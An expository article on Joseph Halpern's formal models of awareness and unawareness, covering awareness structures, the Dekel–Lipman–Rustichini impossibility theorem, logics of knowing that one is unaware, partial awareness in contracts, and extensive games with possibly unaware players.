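# Joseph Halpern on awareness and unawareness in formal models of agents

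## How can a model describe an agent that has never thought of something?

Epistemic logic is the logic of knowledge and belief. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists use it to model precisely what an agent (a person, a firm, a computer program) knows about the world and about what other agents know. Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell University, has worked on such models since the 1980s. In the usual model, an agent can be unsure whether a fact holds, but it must have thought of the fact. Much of Halpern's work addresses this defect, which he and his co-authors correct by adding awareness to the model. Being aware of a fact, or of a move in a game, means having it in mind, even without knowing whether the fact is true or the move will be made.

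The usual model starts from possible worlds, also called states, each of which is a complete way things might be. An agent's uncertainty is the set of worlds it considers possible. Someone who has not yet opened the curtains considers both rainy and dry worlds possible. She knows a statement φ, written Kφ, when φ is true in every world she considers possible. Economists usually add that a partition divides the worlds into separate cells, and that at any world the agent considers possible exactly the worlds in the same cell. It follows that whatever she knows is true, that she knows what she knows, and that when she does not know something, she knows that she does not. Logicians call this last property negative introspection.

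The model gives agents far too much knowledge. "It is raining or it is not raining" is true in every world, so the agent knows it, and she knows every other logical truth, however long, for the same reason. If φ and "φ implies ψ" are true in all the worlds she considers possible, then so is ψ, and she knows that too. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka pointed this out in 1962 and named it logical omniscience.

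The economist Burkhard Schipper, in his survey *Awareness* (2014), gives two reasons why real agents fall short. One is limited reasoning, since mathematicians work hard to find theorems even when they have all the concepts. The other is lacking the concept itself, which uncertainty alone models poorly. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, describe a man who contracts to have a house built and does not foresee that city regulations rule out the driveway he wants. (The economist Oliver Hart had missed this when planning his own home.) If the man were only uncertain about the regulations, he would know that he did not know them, and could ask. It seems absurd to say that of someone who has never thought about them.

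### Three logics from 1985

In *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (1985), Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern offered three logics for people or machines with limited reasoning. Both were at IBM's Almaden Research Center when the journal version, which later authors cite as 1988, came out.

Fagin and Halpern built one of their logics on earlier work by Hector Levesque, who had separated the beliefs an agent explicitly holds from those implicit in them. Levesque used partial situations, which leave some statements undecided, and incoherent situations, in which a statement can be both true and false. His agent can believe p and "p implies q" without believing q, and can also believe "p and not p". Fagin and Halpern extended the idea to many agents with beliefs about one another's beliefs. Their agents may be unaware of some primitive propositions, the basic statements from which longer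 formulas are built, but an agent who believes p and "p implies q" also believes q, and no agent believes "p and not p".

Another of the logics, local reasoning, treats an agent as a "society of minds". At each world the agent has several frames of mind, each with its own set of possible worlds, and it believes p if p is true throughout any one of these sets. A person can therefore believe p at the office and not-p at home. *Belief, awareness, and limited reasoning* (1988) shows that the agent still cannot believe the single statement "p and not-p", because no frame of mind contains a world where it is true. The agent's implicit beliefs come from pooling its frames of mind, and the pooled beliefs can be contradictory.

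The remaining one, the logic of general awareness, is the one that Halpern and others went on to develop. Halpern and Rêgo, in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness* (2006), restate it in full. Leandro Rêgo was then at Cornell with Halpern. A model for n agents, called an awareness structure, is a list M = (S, π, 𝒦₁, …, 𝒦ₙ, 𝒜₁, …, 𝒜ₙ), in which

- S is a set of worlds;
- π assigns true or false to each primitive proposition at each world;
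- 𝒦ᵢ is a relation between worlds, and contains the pair (s, t) when agent i, at world s, considers world t possible;
- 𝒜ᵢ(s) is the set of formulas of which agent i is aware at s.

Truth at a world s then works as follows:

- p is true at s if π(s, p) = true;
- ¬φ ("not φ") is true at s if φ is not;
- φ ∧ ψ is true at s if φ and ψ both are;
- Kᵢφ is true at s if φ is true at every t for which (s, t) is in 𝒦ᵢ;
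- Aᵢφ is true at s if φ is in 𝒜ᵢ(s);
- Xᵢφ is true at s if Aᵢφ and Kᵢφ are both true at s.

Without 𝒜ᵢ, this is the ordinary model. The old operator K now stands for implicit knowledge. The operator X stands for explicit knowledge, and it holds for a formula exactly when both K and A do.

Suppose a model with two worlds, s and t, describes a novice investor who has never heard of a price-earnings ratio. Let p be "the company will make a profit this year", which is true at s and false at t. Let r be "the company's price-earnings ratio is above twenty", which is true at both. At each world, she considers both worlds possible, and her awareness set contains every formula built from p alone and none that mentions r.

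| Formula | Implicitly known (K) | Aware (A) | Explicitly known (X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | no | yes | no |
| p or not p | yes | yes | yes |
| r | yes | no | no |
| r or not r | yes | no | no |
| not Xp | yes | yes | yes |
| not Xr | yes | no | no |

She is uncertain about p and explicitly knows that she does not know p. She has no explicit knowledge about r at any level, not even of the tautology "r or not r".

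Fagin and Halpern placed no restriction on the awareness set, so a modeller can fill it to suit the purpose. For example, "agent i is aware of φ" can mean "agent i can compute the truth value of φ in time t". Suppose a program can check a very long tautology in an hour but not in a second. The program implicitly knows the tautology in both cases, but it explicitly knows it only when t is set at an hour, because the formula is then in the awareness set. The logic does not model the computation, so the modeller has to work out which formulas belong in the set. An agent may also be aware of "p and q" but not of "q and p". Schipper illustrates how order can matter with a person who reads down a list of search results and stops at the first good one.

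Most later work adopts a much stricter definition, called awareness generated by primitive propositions, under which an agent is aware of a formula exactly when it is aware of every primitive proposition in it. The investor satisfies this condition. Such an agent still reasons perfectly within its vocabulary, so the assumption removes omniscience only about unfamiliar concepts. Schipper doubts that the assumption is harmless even as an account of what people can conceive of, since people who can think of each of several things sometimes fail to connect them.

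Kubono and Tojo (2025) also criticize the equation of X with "K and A". *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* describes a student in a geometry exam who must say whether angle x is 30 degrees. The proof needs the theorem about exterior angles, which she once learned but does not have in mind, so she is also unaware of an intermediate step that relies on it. The answer follows from things she implicitly knows, and she is aware of the answer because the question mentions it. By the 1988 definition she therefore explicitly knows it, although she has no way to reach it. Kubono and Tojo instead treat worlds as indistinguishable to her when they differ only in matters of which she is unaware. From the actual world she then cannot rule out a world where the intermediate step is false, and from that world she cannot rule out one where the angle is not 30 degrees,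 so she no longer explicitly knows the answer. The example is convincing if explicit knowledge means knowledge ready for use. It also shows that restricting a perfect reasoner's conclusions to subjects the agent is aware of is not enough to model an imperfect reasoner.

### The theorem of Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini

Economists began studying unawareness because of contracts that fail to provide for unforeseen contingencies. Their standard model was a set of states Ω with no formal language. An event E is a set of states, K(E) is the set of states at which the agent knows E, and U(E) is the set at which it is unaware of E. Several economists had hoped to model unawareness by dropping the assumption that the agent's information partitions the states, and with it negative introspection.

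Dekel and colleagues illustrate the hope with Sherlock Holmes's Dr Watson. In state a there is a human intruder and the dog barks; in state b there is a canine intruder and the cat howls; in state c there is no intruder and no noise. Watson draws the right conclusion from a noise and none from silence, so at a he considers only a possible, at b only b, and at c all three. At c he does not know that a human broke in, and he does not know that he does not know it, so he seems unaware of {a}. But c is the only state where this happens, so the event "Watson is unaware of {a}" is {c}. At every state, Watson knows that he does not know {c}, so he is aware of {c}. He is therefore aware of being unaware of {a} in particular.

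Their theorem shows that no cleverer choice of states avoids the trouble. It uses four conditions, with ¬E for the states outside E:

- *Plausibility*: U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E). An agent unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that it does not know E.
- *KU introspection*: K(U(E)) = ∅. An agent never knows that it is unaware of a specific event E. (It may still suspect that there is something it is missing.)
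- *AU introspection*: U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)). An agent unaware of E is unaware of being unaware of E.
- *Necessitation*: K(Ω) = Ω. The agent always knows the event that contains every state, which is to say the tautologies.

Suppose the agent is unaware of E at some state ω.

1. By AU introspection, ω is in U(U(E)).
2. Apply plausibility to the event U(E): ω is in ¬K¬K(U(E)).
3. By KU introspection K(U(E)) is empty, so ¬K(U(E)) is all of Ω, and ω is in ¬K(Ω).
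4. By necessitation K(Ω) is all of Ω, so ¬K(Ω) is empty and cannot contain ω.

So U(E) is empty for every E, which means the agent is not unaware of any event. The statement "I do not know that I am unaware of E" is true in every state, so by necessitation the agent knows it, but an agent unaware of E could not know it. Replacing necessitation with monotonicity (if E implies F, then knowing E implies knowing F) hardly helps, because an agent unaware of even one event then knows nothing.

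Dekel and colleagues trace the result to two assumptions behind standard state spaces. One is that all states are real possibilities, where ordinary logic applies. The other, event-sufficiency, is that the set of states in which a fact is true determines whether the agent knows the fact and whether it is aware of it. Awareness structures drop event-sufficiency. In the investor's model, "p or not p" and "r or not r" are true in exactly the same worlds, but she is aware only of the first. With X as the knowledge operator, she satisfies plausibility and both introspection conditions, and the proof fails at step 4. The sentence "she does not explicitly know that she is unaware of r" is true in both worlds, but she does not explicitly know it because it mentions r. Necessitation therefore fails for X, though it still holds for K.

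In *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, Fritz and Lederman (2015) object that the theorem does not rule out standard state spaces, because its proof needs the conditions on unawareness to hold at every state, including states that are in the model only to represent what the agent has not excluded. They construct a three-state model in which necessitation holds throughout, the other conditions hold at the one state meant to be real, and the agent there is unaware of something. The objection to the 1998 proof is fair, but another of their results shows that standard models still cannot represent an agent who is aware of some events and not others, if awareness is generated by primitive propositions, as it most often is in this literature. Awareness of this kind satisfies two conditions: awareness of a conjunction brings awareness of its parts, and awareness of a negation brings awareness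 of what it negates. An agent aware of any event E is then aware of Ω, since E is the same set as "E and Ω". The agent is therefore also aware of the empty event, since Ω is its negation, and so of every event F, since the empty event is the same set as "the empty event and F". Fritz and Lederman reply that being aware can mean attending to something, having the concepts for it or being able to process it, and that in two of these senses a person can be aware of a conjunction without being aware of each part.

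### The economists' models

Modica and Rustichini (1999), in *Unawareness and Partitional Information Structures*, instead gave up the assumption that every state is a full possibility. Their model has objective states, described in the whole vocabulary, and subjective states, described only in the words the agent has. At an objective state, the agent considers a set of subjective states possible. The investor's two subjective states are "profit" and "no profit", and r is neither true nor false at either of them. The model defines awareness through knowledge, without a separate awareness set. An agent is aware of φ if it knows φ or knows that it does not know φ. The investor neither knows r nor knows that they do not know r, and so is unaware of it.

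Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Schipper extended the approach to many agents in the 2000s. They use a lattice of state spaces, ordered from poorer to richer vocabularies, with maps that send each state to its description in any poorer space. At any state, the states an agent considers possible all lie in one space, either that state's own or a poorer one. Their frames need no formal language, which suits game theorists, who rarely specify one.

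Halpern, in *Alternative Semantics for Unawareness* (2001), showed that the Modica–Rustichini approach is a special case of his earlier approach with Fagin. The key step is that the definition through knowledge is correct in an awareness structure with partitions where awareness is generated by primitive propositions. Suppose the agent is aware of φ. If φ is true at every world in its cell of the partition, which contains the worlds it considers possible, it explicitly knows φ. Otherwise φ is false at some world in the cell, so the agent does not know φ at any world in the cell. It is aware of this fact, which uses no new vocabulary, and so explicitly knows it. Conversely, explicitly knowing φ, or explicitly knowing that it does not know φ, requires awareness of φ. Without partitions the equivalence can fail. Watson at c might have the human intruder in mind but be bad at drawing conclusions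 from silence, and the definition would still class him as unaware.

Halpern and Rêgo, in *Interactive Unawareness Revisited* (2008), extended the comparison to the many-agent lattice models and gave translations in both directions. The two approaches are essentially equivalent under two requirements. Primitive propositions must generate awareness, and each agent must know what it is aware of, so that its awareness set is the same in all the worlds it considers possible. (The second requirement can be dropped if the relations 𝒦ᵢ need not be transitive or Euclidean, the properties behind the two kinds of introspection.) The equivalence is limited to formulas about explicit knowledge, so K in the lattice models translates as X. It also requires counting a formula as valid in a lattice model if it is never false, even if it is undefined at some states. Awareness sets that depend on computing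 time or on the order of a sentence don't meet these conditions.

Equivalence in this sense did not settle which approach is better. Schipper gives the example of a firm worth $100 a share. Its owner is aware of a possible lawsuit that would lower the value of each share by $20, but has never thought of a possible innovation that would raise it by $20. A potential buyer has thought of the innovation but not the lawsuit. Fagin and Halpern's structure for this example has two awareness sets and four worlds, one for each combination of whether the lawsuit and the innovation occur. An analyst can see from the structure that the owner explicitly knows that the buyer is unaware of the lawsuit. But the buyer could not use it to reason about her own position, because looking at it would make her aware of the lawsuit. Schipper objects that awareness structures show only an outsider's view, which is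 a drawback in game theory, where each player has to reason from the situation as that player sees it. He also finds it hard to make sense of implicit knowledge that is not explicit, such as the owner's implicit knowledge that he is unaware of the innovation.

Halpern and Rêgo note the opposite gap in the lattice models, which have no objective state. At a given state, such a model represents what the agent considers possible in the agent's own vocabulary. As a result, Gaia Belardinelli and Rasmus Rendsvig point out in *Awareness Logic* (2020), nothing in the model determines what the agent's information implies about matters of which it is unaware. To include both views, they start with an ordinary possible-worlds model in the full vocabulary, copy it for every smaller vocabulary, and give each agent a map from each world to its counterpart in the copy that contains only the words that agent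 has. The original model is the outsider's view, and the copy the map leads to is the agent's. This separates uncertainty from unawareness, which the lattice of Heifetz, Meier and Schipper represents with a single device. With partitions and three conditions on the maps, the two kinds of model satisfy the same formulas.

In *Implicit Knowledge in Unawareness Structures*, Belardinelli and Schipper (2023) defined implicit knowledge inside the lattice models, deriving it from explicit knowledge instead of the other way round. They also built families of Fagin–Halpern models, one for each vocabulary, that can serve as the agents' subjective views, and proved the two constructions equivalent. So the complaint about the outsider's view now applies only to using one structure for everybody, not to the 1988 approach itself.

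The meaning of implicit knowledge is harder to agree on, and Belardinelli and Schipper present the dispute as a dinner conversation between an economist and a computer scientist. The economist wants a theory that can be tested by observing people's choices. Unawareness can be tested this way. Suppose someone chooses between contracts that differ only in what they pay if a contingency occurs, and between contracts that differ only in what they pay if it does not. If neither difference ever affects the choice, the economist concludes that the person is unaware of the contingency. Implicit knowledge can't be tested this way, because the test would have to raise the matter, which would make the knowledge explicit. The computer scientist has in mind distributed systems, whose designers know from how they built a system what information it holds, whether or not the system has computed it yet.

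## Can an agent know that there is something it is unaware of?

A family doctor who refers a patient to an oncologist expects the oncologist to think of ways to help the patient that have never occurred to her. She cannot say what they are, because she has not thought of them. Halpern and Rêgo used this example in 2006 to introduce awareness of unawareness, the realisation that there may be something one has not conceived of.

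The 1988 logic cannot express the doctor's knowledge that there is something she is unaware of. It can express only that she is unaware of a particular φ. If awareness is generated by primitive propositions, she can never explicitly know this, because she would have to be aware of φ to know it. Nor can she explicitly know "I am unaware of q or I am unaware of r", because she would have to be aware of both q and r.

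### Quantifying over formulas

Halpern and Rêgo added variables x, y, … that stand for formulas, together with "for all x" (∀x) and "there exists x" (∃x). If i is the doctor and j the oncologist, the doctor's knowledge becomes

Xᵢ∃x(Aⱼx ∧ ¬Aᵢx),

which means that i explicitly knows that there is something of which j is aware and i is not.

The formula ∀xφ is true at a world if φ is true there for every quantifier-free sentence that can replace x, and ∃xφ is short for ¬∀x¬φ. Earlier logics of this kind usually let a variable stand for a set of worlds. Halpern and Rêgo substitute sentences instead, because an agent may be aware of only one of two sentences that are true in the same worlds. They exclude sentences that contain quantifiers because allowing them would make the definition circular. For example, ∀x x means that every sentence is true, so checking it would require checking every sentence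 that can replace x, including ∀x x itself. With quantifier-free substitutes, each replacement leaves a formula with fewer variables, so the process ends.

The position of the quantifier matters. Compare

- Kᵢ∃x(Aⱼx ∧ ¬Aᵢx), and
- ∃xKᵢ(Aⱼx ∧ ¬Aᵢx).

Suppose the doctor is aware only of p and considers two worlds possible. In one, the oncologist is aware of p and of a drug trial, q. In the other, the oncologist is aware of p and of a genetic test, r. In both worlds the oncologist is aware of something the doctor is not, so the formula that begins with Kᵢ is true. The formula that begins with ∃x is false because it requires a single sentence that the oncologist, but not the doctor, is aware of in both worlds.

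Halpern and Rêgo's own worked example has an investor (agent 1) and a broker (agent 2). Let p be "the NASDAQ index is more likely to rise than fall tomorrow" and q be "Amazon will announce a huge increase in earnings tomorrow". There is one world, where both are true, and each agent considers only that world possible. The investor's awareness set contains p and the formula ∃x(A₂x ∧ ¬A₁x). The broker's contains p, q, A₂q, ¬A₁q and the conjunction A₂q ∧ ¬A₁q. It follows that

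- both explicitly know p, and only the broker explicitly knows q;
- the broker explicitly knows that he is aware of q and the investor is not;
- the investor explicitly knows that the broker is aware of something he is not.

With only one world there is no uncertainty, so the investor implicitly knows everything that is true, including that he is unaware of q. He doesn't know this explicitly only because it is not in his awareness set. Oddly, the broker explicitly knows that the investor is unaware of q, but not that there is something the investor is unaware of, because that second formula is missing from the broker's awareness set. A modeller can rule this out by requiring that anyone aware of a statement about a particular sentence is also aware of the corresponding "there exists" statement. This requirement is met if awareness is generated by primitive propositions.

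Halpern and Rêgo gave the logic a complete axiomatization, a set of axioms and rules that prove exactly the valid formulas (those true at every world of every model). The result requires infinitely many primitive propositions, because with finitely many, "for all x" can amount to a finite list of cases, which would require extra axioms.

The valid formulas are recursively enumerable, meaning that a computer generating all the proofs will eventually confirm any valid formula. But validity in this logic is undecidable, so no program can correctly determine whether every formula is valid or not. If a search hasn't found a proof, the formula may be invalid or the proof may simply be long. Halpern and Rêgo proved undecidability by translating into their logic a part of first-order logic already known to be undecidable. The result surprised them somewhat, since the philosopher Kit Fine had shown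 in 1970 that a similar logic is decidable. Fine's logic had one agent, the usual partition and no awareness. Adding either awareness or a second agent makes it undecidable.

### An agent unsure whether it is aware of everything

The 2006 logic turned out to have a more serious problem. Walker (2011), in *Unawareness with "Possible" Possible Worlds*, illustrates it with Martha, an inexperienced gambler. By the rules she knows, no other hand can beat hers, and she does in fact know all the rules. But she suspects that there may be others she has never heard of, so she doesn't bet. This seems perfectly reasonable, yet the logic cannot describe her under the two standard assumptions, that awareness is generated by primitive propositions and that agents know what they are aware of:

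1. The sentence "Martha is aware of everything", ∀xAx, contains no primitive propositions, so she is automatically aware of it. She therefore explicitly knows it if it is true in every world she considers possible, and explicitly knows its negation if it is false in all of them.
2. Since she knows what she is aware of, her awareness set is the same in all those worlds.
3. All worlds share one language, so "for all x" also covers the same sentences in each.
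4. So ∀xAx is either true in all the worlds she considers possible or false in all of them, and she knows which.

Martha would thus be certain that there are no further rules. If the doctor is unaware of anything, she would be certain that she is unaware of something, whatever her evidence.

In *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* (2009), Halpern and Rêgo kept the formulas and both assumptions but gave up the single language at step 3. Each world s has its own set of primitive propositions, ℒ(s). A formula can be true at s only if all its primitive propositions are in ℒ(s). At s, "for all x" covers only sentences in the language of s, and an agent can be aware only of those sentences.

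Let p be a rule Martha knows and q a rule she has never heard of. Suppose there are two worlds, s with language {p} and t with language {p, q}. In either world, Martha is aware only of p and considers both s and t possible.

| | At s, language {p} | At t, language {p, q} |
|---|---|---|
| She is aware of p | true | true |
| She is aware of q | undefined | false |
| She is aware of everything (∀xAx) | true | false |
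| She explicitly knows that she is aware of everything | false | false |
| She explicitly knows that she is not aware of everything | false | false |

Martha's awareness is the same in both worlds, but it covers the whole language at s and not at t, so she is unsure whether she is aware of everything. At s, she knows of each sentence in the language that she is aware of it, but she does not know that she is aware of every sentence. The Barcan axiom in the 2006 logic would have implied that she does know this, so Halpern and Rêgo had to weaken the axiom.

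Martha can consider possible a world whose language contains q because, Halpern and Rêgo argue, q is only a label there for a concept she does not understand, and replacing it with another unused label would change nothing she knows. They similarly use virtual moves in games as placeholders for moves a player cannot describe. The number of labels does matter. If the doctor thinks that the oncologist is aware of something she is not, and that a surgeon is aware of something neither of them is, she must consider possible a world with at least two labels. She can also have some information about what a label stands for, such as that the oncologist knows it to be true. Halpern and Rêgo point out that people who learn enough about such a thing will eventually name it, but the logic does not model a language that grows.

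The revision also brought the logic closer to the economists' models. Since q is undefined at s, Martha does not even implicitly know "q or not q", though she implicitly knows "p or not p". So one can define awareness of φ as K(φ or not φ), and K then behaves much as explicit knowledge did in the 1988 logic. If the worlds an agent considers possible form a partition, the formulas that use K but no quantifiers obey exactly the same axioms as in the lattice models of Heifetz, Meier and Schipper. This definition agrees with the awareness sets if every proposition an agent is unaware of is undefined at some world the agent considers possible. Martha's model meets this condition, and so does a model of a doctor who is certain that she is missing something, provided that the worlds she considers possible have different labels, such as {p, q} and {p, r}.

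### Alternatives

The economists Oliver Board and Kim-Sau Chung found the same problem independently and also let the language vary between worlds. In *Object-Based Unawareness* (2007), they developed a logic from first-order modal logic in which agents are unaware of objects instead of formulas, and quantifiers range over objects. Giacomo Sillari took much the same approach. This approach suits cases like that of a doctor who has never heard of a certain drug, and *Object-Based Unawareness: Theory and Applications* (2022) uses it to justify the legal doctrine that courts should read an ambiguous contract term against the party that drafted it. But Ågotnes and Alechina (2014) point out in *A Logic for Reasoning about Knowledge of Unawareness* that quantifying over objects is not in general enough to express that someone is unaware of some statement.

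Ågotnes and Alechina wanted a logic that computers could use for automated reasoning, so they replaced quantifiers with two kinds of basic formula, Cᵢ for "i is aware of everything" and Rᵢⱼ for "j is aware of everything of which i is aware". The doctor's knowledge becomes Xᵢ¬Rⱼᵢ, and Martha's doubt becomes ¬XᵢCᵢ ∧ ¬Xᵢ¬Cᵢ. The logic is decidable. Testing whether a formula can be true is PSPACE-complete, so an algorithm can do it with memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the formula. Ordinary epistemic logic for several agents is in the same class.

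This logic covers all of Halpern and Rêgo's motivating examples, but it cannot express a variant of one suggested by Yoram Moses, in which an investor explicitly knows that there is something that the broker explicitly *knows* and of which the investor is unaware. The reason is that Rᵢⱼ compares only what agents are aware of. Ågotnes and Alechina also let a statement be true at a world even if it is outside that world's language. They argue that it was true in the Middle Ages that a hydrogen atom consists of one proton and one electron, although nobody then could have been aware of it.

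Walker objects to letting the language vary between states. If Martha knows all the rules, then a world where the game has another rule is what Walker calls an "impossible" state, because it applies a different standard of what counts as being aware of everything. Decision theorists need to specify what each choice would yield in every state, and Walker doubts that anyone could do so for an impossible one. In Walker's model, all states share one language, and each includes a conjecture by the agent about whether she is aware of everything. Her beliefs about this depend on her conjectures, while whether she is in fact aware of everything depends on her awareness. Martha can therefore be aware of everything in every state and still be unsure whether she is, if her conjecture is "yes" in one state and "no" in another.

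Walker's model can also describe Eunice, a social worker who is mistakenly confident that she has thought of everything that could be wrong in a family. In Halpern and Rêgo's revised logic, she could not have this false confidence if the worlds she considers possible form a partition, because whatever she knew would be true. But Walker's model has only one agent and no general quantifier, so it cannot express the doctor's knowledge about the oncologist. It also leaves Martha's doubt without content, because she worries that there may be an extra rule and none of the states she considers possible contains one.

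Halpern and Rêgo remarked that it was unclear how to express knowledge of unawareness directly in the lattice models. In *Interactive Awareness of Unawareness*, Schipper (2022) responds by giving every state a "domain of discourse", a set of events that can include some that the state's own vocabulary cannot express. Schipper compares this to a German who hears an Inuit speaker say "Today we got muruaneq". The German has no idea what would make the statement true, but can tell that there is something to understand. Quantifiers range over this domain, so an agent who is unsure what it contains can be unsure whether she is aware of everything. This is close to giving each world its own language, but it uses events, which economists are used to, and needs no formal language.

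In one of Schipper's examples, a person is choosing between two experts. She knows that one is aware of something that neither she nor the other expert has thought of. She also knows that the other expert knows something the first does not. So she may have reason to consult both, although she cannot say what either would tell her.

### Partial awareness

In all these models, an agent is either aware of a given thing or not. In *Partial Awareness* (2018), Halpern and the economist Evan Piermont consider cases in between. They describe a computer buyer who has read a magazine article about quantum computers. She knows that they can factor integers faster than ordinary computers, but has never heard of the qubit states they depend on. She can think about what a quantum computer would be worth to her without knowing what makes a computer quantum.

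Their logic has objects, properties that objects can have, and concepts, which are combinations of properties using "and", "or" and "not". An agent can be aware of a concept without being aware of the properties that define it. If QC is the concept of a quantum computer and C the property of being a computer, the buyer can explicitly know

∃Y∀x(QC(x) ⇔ C(x) ∧ Y(x)),

which means that some property Y distinguishes quantum computers from other computers. As in the revised logic of 2009, each world has its own language. A concept's definition can also differ from world to world, so she may be unsure what it is. Both Halpern and Rêgo's logic and that of Board and Chung can be translated into this one. It too has a complete axiomatization (if there are infinitely many properties) and is undecidable.

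Halpern and Piermont apply the logic to contracts. A buyer who is uncertain whether a product has a feature she wants can protect herself by making the sale conditional on that feature, but a buyer who is unaware of the feature cannot write that condition. Economists usually treat a contract as a function from states to outcomes, which hides this difficulty. Halpern and Piermont instead treat it as a list of sentences, exactly one of which is true in any state, with an outcome for each. The contract can include only sentences that both parties are aware of.

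Suppose that a buyer wants a certain computer only if it has property Q, but neither she nor the seller is aware of Q. Both are aware of P, of the concept QC, and of a property R that only money has. The buyer considers three states possible:

| State | The computer has | Definition of QC | Is it a QC? | Does she want it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P and Q | P and Q | yes | yes |
| 2 | P only | P and Q | no | no |
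| 3 | neither | not P, not Q and not R | yes | no |

If the contract requires only a quantum computer, she will also have to buy in state 3, where "quantum computer" means something else. But "it has P and it is a quantum computer" is true only in state 1, so under that condition she gets the computer exactly when she wants it, without mentioning Q.

Halpern and Piermont prove that this works quite generally. Suppose both parties are aware of the same things, consider finitely many states possible, and value objects only according to properties and concepts they are aware of. Then there is a contract that both can state and will accept, and that leaves no mutually beneficial trade undone. If each party also knows what the other is aware of, and they care only about properties they are aware of and not about concepts, they can do equally well without mentioning concepts. The assumption about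 values can fail, as when people buy a stock because others are buying it and they assume it has some merit they cannot identify. Halpern and Piermont suspect that this helps explain the high prices of some cryptocurrencies.

The parties also need to be aware of the same things. Suppose one owner would keep her object only if it had P, the other would keep his only if it had Q, and each is unaware of the property that matters to the other. They should trade exactly when neither object has the property its owner cares about, but neither can propose a contract that says so. Halpern and Piermont think it is reasonable to assume shared awareness once both have read the contract, since reading a clause makes a person aware of what it mentions. A party drafting a contract may therefore prefer to leave out a clause that would make the other party aware of something.

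## How should people play a game when some cannot conceive of all the moves?

Leaving a clause out of a contract to keep the other party unaware of something is a strategic choice. Game theory studies such choices, but its standard models assume that all the players know the whole game, including every move anyone could make. Halpern and Rêgo (2007) dropped this assumption in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*. (They first presented the work in 2006, and later authors cite the 2014 journal version.) Their examples include disreputable companies whose customers don't realise they can complain, and an army with a technology its enemy has never thought of.

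A game can be represented as a tree. At each node a player or chance moves, and each complete path ends with a payoff for every player. An information set is a group of nodes that the player who moves there cannot tell apart. A strategy gives a player's move at each of her information sets. A set of strategies, one for each player, is a Nash equilibrium if no player could do better by changing only her own strategy.

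Halpern and Rêgo's main example has two players, A and B. A moves first. If she plays down, the game ends and each player gets 1. If she plays across, B moves next. If B then plays down, A gets 2 and B gets 3, and if B plays across, A gets 0 and B gets 2. In one Nash equilibrium, A plays across and B plays down.

But suppose A has never thought of B's move down. As far as she can see, playing across will get her 0, so she plays down and both players get 1. The usual argument for Nash equilibrium is that A would have no reason to change her strategy even if she knew B's. That argument does not apply here, because she cannot conceive of the strategy B would use.

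### A separate game for each point of view

Halpern and Rêgo start from an underlying game, an ordinary tree with all the real moves. An augmented game is a tree built from these moves that also records, at each node, which courses of play the player to move is aware of. Her awareness must be the same at all nodes she cannot tell apart, and it can grow during play but not shrink. For example, B might not realise that he can play down until he sees A play across. An augmented game can also contain chance moves that determine who is aware of what but do not affect the payoffs.

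A single augmented game is not enough, because the players may picture the game differently. The full model is a triple (𝒢, Γᵐ, ℱ), in which

- 𝒢 is a countable set of augmented games;
- Γᵐ, the modeler's game, is the one that describes what really happens, including how awareness changes;
- ℱ is a map that takes any node in any of these games to the game that the player moving there believes she is playing, and to the information set she believes she is at.

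The map has to satisfy ten conditions. The main ones, in words, are these:

- A player's picture of the game contains exactly the courses of play she is aware of.
- Nobody in her picture is aware of anything that she is unaware of.
- At every node where she thinks she may be, she would believe in this same game.
- Her picture changes only if she becomes aware of more.
- She expects other players to make only moves that they are aware of.

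Information sets also need a new interpretation. Normally a player considers every node in her information set possible, but when players can be unaware of moves, the set may contain nodes she cannot conceive of. Halpern and Rêgo therefore define an information set as the nodes at which the player has received the same signals. If Bob has never thought of defecting in a prisoner's dilemma and cannot yet see what Alice did, his information set in the modeler's game still includes the node where she defected.

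### Generalized Nash equilibrium

In an ordinary game, a strategy is a complete plan that a player could make in advance. Nobody can plan for moves she has not thought of, so Halpern and Rêgo give each player a separate *local strategy* for each game she might believe she is playing. A generalized Nash equilibrium is a set σ* of local strategies, one for each pair (i, Γ′) of a player and a game that this player might believe in, such that

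EUᵢ(σ*; Γ′) ≥ EUᵢ(σ, σ*₋; Γ′)

for every other local strategy σ that i could use in Γ′. Here EUᵢ(…; Γ′) is i's expected payoff in Γ′, and σ*₋ is the rest of σ*.

This definition treats one player with two views of the game as two players. Suppose A believes she is playing one game, then learns of more moves and believes she is playing another. She cannot change her earlier moves, and she had no reason to prepare for the second game because she did not expect to play a different one. At any time, she can only play well in the game as she then sees it.

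Now suppose that A and B are in fact aware of every move, but A thinks that, with probability p, B has never thought of down. B knows that she thinks so. The model needs three games:

| Game | What happens in it | Who believes in it |
|---|---|---|
| Γᵐ | The game as it is | B, if he is aware of down |
| Γᴬ | Chance first makes B unaware of down (probability p) or aware of it (1 − p) | A |
| Γᴮ | B's only move is across | B, if he is unaware of down, and A as he imagines her |

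In Γᴮ, B can only play across, so A plays down. If B is aware and gets to move, he plays down, which gives him 3 rather than 2. In Γᴬ, A gets 1 from down, while across gives her 0 if B is unaware and 2 if he is aware, an average of 2(1 − p). She therefore plays across if p is less than 1/2, B plays down, and they get 2 and 3. If p is more than 1/2, A plays down and they get 1 each, although both are aware of everything, because she wrongly thinks B is probably unaware.

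The game has another equilibrium for every value of p. If even an aware B would play across, A does best by playing down. B then never has to move, so his bad plan doesn't lower his payoff. The ordinary game has the same unconvincing equilibrium, and game theorists usually exclude it with a stricter concept, sequential equilibrium, which requires players to choose well even at nodes they don't expect to reach. *Generalized Solution Concepts in Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Rêgo and Halpern, 2007) extended that concept to games with awareness.

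To prove that every game with awareness has a generalized Nash equilibrium, Halpern and Rêgo join all the games in 𝒢 into one ordinary game:

1. Chance first picks one of the games, each with some positive probability. (This is possible because 𝒢 is countable.)
2. Play continues in that game, without the branches on which a player would have to make a move she is unaware of.
3. The players are the pairs (i, Γ′). Each pair moves at every node, in any of the games, where i believes that the game is Γ′.
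4. The pair (i, Γ′) gets i's payoff if chance picked Γ′, and 0 otherwise.

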